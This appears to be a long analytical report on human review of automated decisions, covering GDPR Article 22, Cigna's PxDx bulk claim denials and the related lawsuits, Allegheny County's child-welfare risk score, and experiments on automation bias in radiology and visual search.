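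Money-laundering monitoring is also missing from the list. The creditworthiness entry has an exception for detecting financial fraud, and DLA Piper (2026) asks how far it extends. But a bank that monitors payments for laundering usually doesn't need the exception, because it isn't assessing creditworthiness. The law enforcement entries cover systems used by the authorities or on their behalf, whereas a bank monitors its customers to meet its own legal duty. Under Recital 59 of the AI Act, even the public units that analyse banks' reports should not count as high-risk law enforcement when they do this as an administrative task, so it would be odd to treat the banks more strictly.

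William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, a law firm's reading of the draft guidelines, agrees that anti-money-laundering systems will not ordinarily be high-risk unless they also serve a listed purpose. If a bank also designed its money-laundering score to help decide who gets a loan, the combined system could be high-risk. The Commission's draft treats linked components as one system so that providers can't avoid the rules by splitting up the software.

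### An account closure and a side-effect report

Article 22 applies to any solely automated decision that significantly affects the person whose data the software processes, whether the software uses AI or simple rules. It has no list of high-risk uses. The table shows how it applies to the nurse whose transfers triggered an alert and to the woman who fainted after taking a blood-pressure tablet.

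| | Closing the nurse's account | Closing an alert about the nurse | Labelling the woman's report "non-serious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on that person | Loses the account | Usually none | Usually none |
| Does Article 22 apply? | Yes, if staff almost always follow the software | Probably not | Probably not |
| Who is harmed by a mistake | The nurse | Victims of the crime | Other patients |

Suppose the bank's software gives the nurse a laundering score of 96 out of 100, and staff close almost every account that scores above 95. The score then plays a determining role in ending a contract. The SCHUFA ruling expressly covers scores used to end a contract as well as scores used to refuse one. If the bank had bought the score from an outside agency, the agency could be making the automated decision.

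The bank would need an exception, and explicit consent is unlikely. It could argue that automatic closure is necessary for its contract with the nurse, but that is hard to defend when staff could review the few closures each month. The third exception, authorisation by law, is more promising, since the GDPR's preamble mentions laws that allow automated decisions for monitoring fraud and tax evasion. But such a law must include safeguards, and from July 2027 Article 76(5) of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will require meaningful human intervention before a bank drops a customer.

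The contract exception may become easier to use. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The company would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract. The proposal is separate from the 2026 changes to the AI Act, which did not alter Article 22.

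The side-effect report leads to a different answer, even though it contains health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. If the software labels the woman's report "non-serious", her treatment and legal rights stay the same. The label affects when a regulator learns about the tablet's suspected side effect, and a delay could harm thousands of other patients. Article 22 doesn't protect those patients, because the software made no decision about them and may hold no data on them. Drug safety laws protect them.

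The answer would change if the company used the report to decide something about the woman herself. Suppose she received the tablets through a patient support programme, and software automatically stopped her supply because the report contained the word "fainted". That decision would significantly affect her and would be based on her health data, so the company would need her explicit consent or a law that allows such decisions for reasons of substantial public interest.

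## Cigna's bulk denials: doctors signing off on flagged claims

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, checks some medical bills with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software flags a bill for denial, and a company doctor signs the denial. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal documents and interviews with former employees, that the doctors signed in bulk without opening patients' files. Cigna rejects that description, and two lawsuits over the practice are under way.

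### How PxDx worked

US insurers generally pay only for care they consider "medically necessary", and many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Normally a nurse screens the claim, and then a doctor on the insurer's staff, called a medical director, examines it. Former executives told ProPublica that this process could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Many tests cost no more than that, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay for them without a review.

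In 2010, Cigna brought in Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, to find savings. He led the team that cut the cost of such denials. The team listed tests and procedures, with the diagnoses that justify each one. After treatment, the patient's doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. If the list contains that pair, the software pays the bill and nobody at Cigna reads it. If not, the software puts the claim in a batch for a medical director, who signs the denials electronically. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

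Cigna's filter works in the patient's favour, unlike a bank's alert filter, because Cigna pays the claims that nobody reads. The errors that hurt patients are wrongly flagged claims. Each of these goes to a doctor who could correct the error, so the patient's protection depends entirely on whether the doctor does so.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and in 2021 his own physician ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, which van Terheyden could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses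 the Mark* calls this a poor example, though its writer has little doubt that insurers deny claims they should pay. The case shows that a pair of codes can leave out facts that justify a test, though one case can't show how often the list was wrong.

### 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each

According to the internal documents, Cigna's medical directors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A monthly scorecard listed how many PxDx cases each director had handled, and former Cigna doctors said these were all denials. In a May 2023 follow-up, ProPublica said the average came from spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. Neither article gives the total time recorded or explains when timing started and stopped.

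At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims would take 100 hours for all the directors together. Cheryl Dopke, who signed van Terheyden's denial, rejected 121,000 claims in the two months, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Two other directors denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000. If the total was close to 300,000, these three doctors signed nearly 90% of the denials.

Because this is an average, the directors may have reviewed some claims carefully, but 100 hours left little time for that. Spending two minutes on each of just 1% of the claims would have used up all 100 hours.

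Cigna calls the average inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in the California lawsuit, but does not give another figure. The numbers are credible because they come from Cigna's own records, but no court has tested them yet. Even if the true average were ten times higher, 12 seconds would be enough to compare two codes but far too short to read a medical record.

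A very short time per case is therefore strong evidence that nobody read the file. A doctor needs enough time to find a mistake, but a long time is weaker evidence of a real review, because a doctor can spend ten minutes on a file and still accept the software's answer through automation bias.

*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a medical director, Debby Day, who caught errors in cases that nurses had flagged. These reviews were separate from PxDx. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file, preventing an almost certain denial. She cleared fewer cases than many colleagues, and she says her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job.

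### Cigna's reply

In a press release of 27 July 2023, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx speeds up payments to clinicians for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. According to an undated Cigna fact sheet, the system covers about 50 tests and procedures, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D tests. For vitamin D alone, more than 200 diagnosis codes lead to automatic payment. Cigna also states in the fact sheet that the software pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that its denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims.

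These percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims that PxDx checked, the software checked about 5 million in two months and paid 4.7 million of them.

The documents are hard to reconcile with PxDx's stated purpose of speeding up payment. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It was already paying every claim for this test without review, so PxDx could hardly have made payment faster. Cigna added the test after a company presentation estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

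Cigna says PxDx can't stop anyone from receiving care because the review happens after treatment. That is true of the treatment under review, but a patient who has had to pay $350 for a blood test may decline the next one. Cigna also says that most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in its network should not bill them for the refused amount. But the 2014 presentation acknowledged that out-of-pocket costs could rise.

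Cigna says that medical directors review the mismatches and will discuss them with the treating doctor. The treating doctor can also resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code, and the software will then pay it automatically. This is useful for correcting a typing error, but it also suggests that the code determined the original outcome, since changing the code is enough to reverse it.

The fact sheet describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. Cigna (2025) repeated in its formal answer to the California lawsuit that PxDx is not an "algorithm". Nobody has shown that it uses AI, but matching codes against a list by fixed steps is an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

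Cigna also compares PxDx with Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Cigna says Medicare refuses payment when a diagnosis code does not fit the coverage rules. ProPublica reports that Medicare's system catches wrongly coded claims but does not reject them on medical grounds. Even if Cigna is right, an openly automatic refusal differs from one signed by a doctor.

Cigna says the savings go to its clients, mostly employers, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. Muney told ProPublica that PxDx had undoubtedly saved billions of dollars. By May 2023, Cigna had not provided evidence of how much it had saved or passed on to clients.

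### What the signature adds

A rule that a doctor must make the decision is easy to check on paper, because the file contains a doctor's name and a date. But the signature would look the same whether the doctor had studied the claim or never seen it.

Cigna's fact sheet does not give the number of flagged claims that directors approved, which would show more clearly than the average review time whether the directors or the software determined the outcome. Suppose directors approved 300 of 300,000 flagged claims. Denying every flagged claim without their review would then have changed one result in a thousand, and the software's flag could itself count as the decision under the test in the SCHUFA judgment.

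The directors also had little information they could use to disagree. Cigna told the court that the directors saw the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims didn't even include the patient's race and gender.

In its motion to dismiss the lawsuit, Cigna (2024) relied on Muney's explanation that PxDx was a cheap way to identify claims the company had a right to deny. But medical necessity can depend on symptoms and history that are not in the codes, so only a person who reads the file can tell whether a list that is right for most patients is wrong for van Terheyden.

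### What low appeal rates show

Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. For 300,000 denials, that would be 15,000 appeals. The rate across US insurers may be even lower. PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021.

A 5% appeal rate doesn't mean that the denials were correct, because many patients will pay a few hundred dollars to avoid months of letters, as former Cigna employees told ProPublica. It also doesn't mean that the other 95% of patients paid money they did not owe. Most denials may have been correct, some patients never received a bill, and some doctors resubmitted the claim with a new code, which does not count as an appeal.

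Successful appeals reveal more, but only about the people who appealed. In May 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a congressional committee investigating PxDx, wrote that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within Medicare) appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. For every 1,000 refusals, that makes about 200 appeals and 160 reversals, so about 16% of all refusals were overturned. Nothing is known about the 800 that nobody appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so applying the 80% rate to all refusals would exaggerate the errors. These cases also concerned approval before treatment, so they are only a rough guide to PxDx.

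For a better estimate, independent doctors would have to re-examine a random sample of PxDx denials with the patients' records in front of them.

### The lawsuits

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. The patients alleged that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its medical directors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd held that a plan with this wording does not let an algorithm make the decision, even if a medical director "pushes the button".

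California law also allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation, and noted the allegation that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

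Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The rest of the case concerns who made the decisions, and the patients could win it without proving that any particular test should have been covered.

Three of the six original plaintiffs lost their PxDx claims because they could not rebut Cigna's evidence that it sends a separate letter for each PxDx denial and had sent them none. Patients may find it hard to tell whether software was behind a denial.

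By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask for permission to represent other patients, with written arguments on that request due to finish in March 2027. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. Lawyers are questioning Cigna's witnesses jointly for this case and a similar one in Connecticut, which Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) lists as filed in November 2023.

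### State laws on software and denials

California's older law specified who must make a denial but was unclear about what that person has to read. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history "as applicable", and the patient's individual circumstances.

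The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it would apply to PxDx even if Cigna argued that PxDx merely sorts codes. It also covers reviews after treatment. A director who sees little more than two codes has not considered individual circumstances, though an insurer might argue that a patient's history is not "applicable" to a vitamin D test.

Other states have chosen different wording, which affects whether the process that ProPublica described could continue.

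| Rule | Main requirement for a denial | Would signing a batch comply? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | A clinician considers the patient's individual circumstances | No |
| Arizona, HB 2175, from July 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial individually and must "exercise independent medical judgment" | No |
| Texas, SB 815 | An automated system may not make the denial "wholly or partly" | Probably not, since the flag does most of the work |
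| Maryland, HB 820 | Software may not deny care or replace the clinician's role | Unclear, because Cigna could say the director denied the claim |

None of these laws sets a minimum time per case, but individual review would still make denials more expensive. At five minutes each, 300,000 denials would take 25,000 hours instead of 100, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for two months. Cigna would probably go back to paying many of these small claims without review. Patients would face fewer wrongful bills, and employers would pay for more unnecessary tests.

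The laws also have two large gaps. First, state insurance rules generally do not apply when an employer pays its workers' medical claims itself and hires a company such as Cigna only to administer the plan. Second, the federal law that governs those plans requires them to consult a suitably qualified health professional when a patient appeals a medical judgement, which helps only the few who appeal.

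The second gap is that the rules apply only to denials based on medical necessity. An insurer could write a plan that covers vitamin D tests only for listed diagnoses. Software could then refuse tests for other diagnoses as "not covered", and arguably nobody would need to make a medical judgement. Cigna recorded this kind of reason for refusing Kisting-Leung's ultrasounds, which did not go through PxDx.

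### Medicare's WISeR model

In January 2026 Medicare began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI and other software to review requests for certain services, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency in charge, promised that final decisions to refuse coverage would be made "by licensed clinicians, not machines".

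PxDx might have passed on that wording alone, since Cigna's medical directors are licensed clinicians and signed every denial. The differences in WISeR's process matter more than the promise. Healthcare providers submit medical documents with their requests, so the reviewer has a record to read. If a provider does not request approval in advance, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

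A mistake can also do more harm than under PxDx, because a refusal may come before treatment and delay it. The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, so they gain when their clinicians agree with a recommendation to refuse.

As with PxDx, the figure to ask for is how many of the software's recommended refusals the clinicians overturn.

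## Allegheny County: call screeners working with a risk score, some of it wrong

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using software to score reports of possible child neglect and help staff decide which to investigate. Supervisors overturned between a fifth and a third of the software's strongest recommendations, depending on how researchers counted. For more than a year, a fault made some of the displayed scores wrong, which later allowed researchers to check whether staff had followed the wrong scores.

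### From the call to the decision

Suppose a teacher calls the county's hotline about two siblings, aged 9 and 12, who often come to school hungry and without coats. State law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse, but the county can choose whether to investigate a report of neglect like this one.

A call screener questions the teacher, looks the family up in the county's records, and rates the children's risk and safety. According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), the screener then recommends whether to investigate, and only afterwards runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. A supervisor reads the report and the score and makes the final decision. Staff make more than 80 of these decisions a day, according to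 a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The investigators who visit families never see the score.

The tool counts as a ranking because staff read every report, but it also sets a default for some. The first version marked the highest-risk reports "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate. A supervisor could still override the flag by documenting a reason.

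The current version has two defaults. If the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7, the screener sees "low-risk protocol", and the software preselects no investigation. Supervisors can change either default, and the department says they regularly do.

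### What the score leaves out

The score estimates the likelihood that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years. The developers built the first model from nearly 77,000 past reports and about 800 pieces of data on each, including earlier reports, criminal records and use of public mental health services. That model also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the county later dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

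Removal is an imperfect measure of harm because it depends on what investigators find and what a judge decides, so the model partly learns from the system's past decisions. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* nevertheless says that the score estimates the likelihood of "harm".

The model summarises a family's history, but the screener also knows why someone called. Screeners told Cheng and colleagues that the tool did not properly take the allegation into account. In one report, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's prescribed psychiatric medicine. The tool returned "low-risk protocol", but the screener planned to override it because the allegation was serious and similar to an earlier one. Another family scored 20, but the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no use in an investigation.

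### The faulty scores

When the tool looked up a family's records, some database queries wrongly returned zero. A parent with three earlier reports might appear to have none, which would usually lower the score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones. A recalculated score is "correct" only in the sense that the model should have displayed it, and it could still be a poor prediction.

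Their data covered January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the launch. They left out reports with no displayed score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation. This left 11,802 reports, with 27,575 records of individual children.

The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool's launch, but it chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory flag, the share it investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

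They then compared reports with similar displayed scores. Staff who relied only on the displayed score would have investigated these reports at the same rate, whether or not the score was correct. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. After investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second. Since investigators had not seen the scores, this is some evidence that the screeners had chosen well.

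Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated reports with overstated scores about as often as other reports with the same displayed score, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all reports with a mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake. There were only 41 mistaken flags, according to a follow-up paper, so the 57% has a margin of error of about 15 points and the difference may be due to chance.

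### What the fault can and can't show

These results do not show that anyone noticed a wrong score. Staff who never looked at the tool would have produced much the same pattern, because the history that raised the correct score was also in the records they read. The rise from 58% to 71% suggests that the tool influenced them, but they may have given it little weight in most cases. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found something similar in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones, and they usually explained away scores that conflicted with their decisions, for instance by saying that the algorithm relied too much on the past.

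The fault also wasn't random, and seems to have affected families who were in more danger than even their correct scores suggested. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a second paper with the same main title, compared reports with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds that staff would investigate were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was right. Among investigated families, those whose displayed score was too low also had nearly three times the odds of receiving services or having an earlier case reopened. Staff may therefore have found these families' problems easier to spot than those of families affected by a random error.

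The follow-up also found weak evidence of automation bias. A mistaken mandatory flag, together with the overstated score behind it, multiplied the odds of an investigation by an estimated 2.4, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. With 41 such reports, neither result met the researchers' standard of statistical significance. The higher odds are compatible with the 57% in the first paper, since staff may have investigated mistakenly flagged reports less often than correctly flagged ones but still more often than they would have without the flag.

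De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest reasons why staff could depart from wrong scores. Staff had heard the allegation and could open the records system, which still showed the correct history. Many had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The tool also displayed only a number. If it had listed its inputs, staff might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have relied on the list and not opened the original records. It probably also helped that screeners made a recommendation before they saw the score.

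### Racial gaps with and without staff discretion

Cheng and colleagues estimated that investigating every child who scored 15 or more, with no staff discretion, would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff made the decisions using the tool, the gap was 9 points.

After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

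| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The comparison with the tool alone is not quite fair, because following the tool alone would have meant investigating about 58% of children in the new data, while staff investigated about 47%. Fogliato and colleagues kept the overall investigation rate the same and still found a gap of 15 points for the tool alone and 9 for staff using it. Human discretion therefore reduced the gap that full automation would have produced, but the gap hardly changed when the county gave staff the tool (first two rows).

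In interviews with 13 screeners and supervisors, most of those who discussed race said they did not base decisions on it. Nine thought the tool scored families with many public records too high and families with few too low. For example, the county's mental health data don't include therapy that a family pays for privately. Black families in the county have more contact with public agencies on average, so screeners who discounted public records would narrow the racial gap even if they didn't intend to.

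A smaller gap isn't necessarily better for children, because staff could narrow it by overlooking Black children in danger. The accuracy figures don't show whether the smaller gap is better. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than staff, at 51.0% to 46.5%. With the corrected data, staff were ahead, at 50.4% to 48.4%, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. Accuracy is also hard to measure because an investigation makes the county more likely to remove a child.

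### A randomised trial in Colorado

None of these studies can show whether a score makes children safer. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) tested this in a Colorado county that Allegheny's review identifies as Larimer. The county's tool came from the same designers as Allegheny's and also predicted removal within two years. It did not use the allegation at all.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. The researchers randomly assigned each household to have its scores available or hidden. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and had to agree on whether to investigate. When a score was available, they recorded it in at least 73% of cases, though they didn't have to look at it.

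Access to the score reduced later hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise about 7% of the time, so this result alone falls short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The result for an index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment just met that standard. The share of children with extremely high values on that index fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, although the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. They found no clear effect on removals or repeat reports.

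The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and having it didn't lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Investigators found existing injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Teams with the score also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often in their notes. The benefits were mostly in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that a summary of the family's history let the teams give more attention to the current allegation.

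The evidence on race is much weaker. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other low-scoring children. With it, the two rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

Grimon and Mills have also corrected earlier drafts. One reported that the score made teams slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. That result came from including 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody opened the tool. Another reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities between groups. After they fixed a software error, the estimated reduction was still large but no longer statistically significant.

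The paper also concludes that people with the tool would do better than the tool alone. The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. The researchers instead calculated what such a policy might have achieved, using assumptions that favoured the tool. People with the tool did slightly better on child harm, but the difference was not statistically significant.

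### Critics, families and the county's replies

One objection is that the data reflect how closely public agencies watch a family. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises research arguing that tools such as Allegheny's build excessive surveillance into their predictions. If neighbours and teachers report poor families more readily, those families accumulate records, which can raise their scores and lead to more investigations. *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI failures, reports that an American Civil Liberties Union analysis found that the tool led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents.

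The county has replied that receiving public benefits was associated with lower scores for 45% of families. A supervisor told Cheng and colleagues that other data common among poor families, such as public mental health records, could still raise the score. In November 2018 the county stopped using public benefits as a predictor.

The county also cites a study, co-written by two of the tool's designers, in which the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6% to 1.8% after the launch. Fogliato and colleagues found no significant effect on racial gaps, but they studied the tool's first version, and the county's figure comes from a later one.

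In seven discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, participants said the tool widened surveillance and made the agency more punitive. Some wanted the county to give the money to families instead, and to involve them in decisions about the technology. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied that the concerns "did not appear justified", that nobody had shown participants the evidence on racial gaps, and that some comments were about child welfare in general. This reply addresses the factual claims better than the request to be involved in decisions. A parent could accept every figure in the county's review and still object to the county using old mental health records to decide whether to send an investigator.

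The department also argues that the alternatives are worse. Before the tool, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. That comparison uses the tool's own scores to define risk, so it would favour the tool even if the scores were mediocre. An independent evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), had more mixed results. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, it found that the tool made decisions to investigate more accurate but may have made decisions not to investigate slightly less accurate.

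The tool remained in use despite these objections, according to the county's website in October 2026. By 2024, Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties were using similar tools.

### Why staff could disagree, and what nobody has tested

People in laboratory experiments often follow wrong advice. Four conditions probably helped the Allegheny screeners do better, but none of the studies varied these conditions in an experiment.

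| Condition | What held in Allegheny | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Staff heard the allegation and could open the original records | Inference: no study took this access away |
| Training | Many had learned to screen without a score | Indirect: experienced staff followed scores less closely |
| Authority to disagree | Staff could reject most scores freely, and supervisors could override flags | Weak: 41 mistaken flags |
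| Cases read one by one | A screener and a supervisor handled each report | Inference: no study compared this with bulk review |

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. Experience may not fully explain the difference, since senior workers also investigated far more reports in general. If it explains part of it, this protection against wrong scores will fade as those workers leave. Ten years after Allegheny launched its tool, many of the county's screeners have probably never worked without a score.

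Screeners also had less authority in practice than the written rules suggest. According to the county's review, some screeners interviewed for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They knew so little about how the tool worked that some reran it with slightly different data to see what changed. The county has since planned a training module and feedback on overrides.

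The call screeners read each report separately, which is the clearest difference from Cigna's bulk denials. The other three conditions were also present, so the effect of separate reading alone is unknown.

The county introduced the low-risk protocol after the period that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, so their study did not test its effect on staff. Suppose false zeros lowered the hungry siblings' score from 19 to 12. In 2017, staff would have seen a mid-range score and no recommendation. Today they would see "low-risk protocol", with the option not to investigate already selected. If a mistaken flag can push staff towards an unnecessary investigation, a mistaken low-risk label could lead them to leave a child in danger. The county could test this by having some supervisors decide low-risk reports without seeing the label, and comparing their decisions with those of supervisors who saw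 it.

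## Experiments on over-reliance and on ways to reduce it

The wrong scores in Allegheny County were an accident, so researchers could only compare the affected families with others afterwards. In a laboratory, they can deliberately give wrong advice, choose who sees it, and know the right answer in advance. Most of these experiments use medical images or simple visual puzzles, and far fewer use files like the ones that call screeners and bank analysts read.

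### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system that the radiologists believed was real. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

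| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the difference between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If very experienced radiologists would have rated 70% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 12 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 25. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

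*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, warns against applying these figures directly to practice. The simulated system was wrong in 30% of cases after a perfect start, and doctors would probably stop trusting a real product that failed so often. They might trust a product that is wrong 1% of the time more than they trusted the simulated system.

Experience mattered more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the share was 63% both times. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, so the lack of any effect among very experienced readers may be partly luck.

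The software error that matters most in triage is a miss, which, unlike a false alarm, gives the reader no spot to check. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested the effect of such misses on ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, and six weeks later read them again with a commercial product that marks suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the product failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, so a typical reader missed four or five more of these cancers.

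All ten readers worked without AI first, which makes the result harder to interpret. Specificity rose from 21% to 39% on healthy patients whose mammograms the product had wrongly marked. If readers had simply become less willing to call patients back in the second round, that would explain both this rise and the original result. Ruling this out would require another group that read the mammograms twice without AI. Eye-tracking somewhat supports the explanation that the software made readers less thorough, because they looked at slightly fewer points per second on the unmarked cancers.

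The researchers advise vendors to set thresholds that avoid missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. But checking more marks takes longer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the study, readers took a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none.

This kind of software can still improve results overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which is efficient when the software has marked the right area but risks missing a cancer elsewhere.

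### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied the low prevalence effect mostly with simple searches. In *Why do we miss rare targets?*, Rich and colleagues (2008) had people look for a target, such as a letter T among Ls, and varied how often it appeared. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this and similar experiments as showing that untrained people miss 40% or more of targets when a target appears in 10% of searches or fewer. Rich and colleagues found that people seemed to stop looking too early in difficult searches and to give the usual answer out of habit in easy ones. Forcing people to wait before answering fixed only the habitual answering.

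Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated a person's ability to tell targets from other items, written d′, from the amount of evidence the person demands before reporting a target, written c. In the standard model,

share of targets caught = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of other items wrongly flagged = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

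where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2. With c at 0, the reviewer catches 84% of targets and wrongly flags 16% of other items. If c rises to 0.9, the reviewer catches only 54% and wrongly flags 3%, although the ability to tell them apart has not changed.

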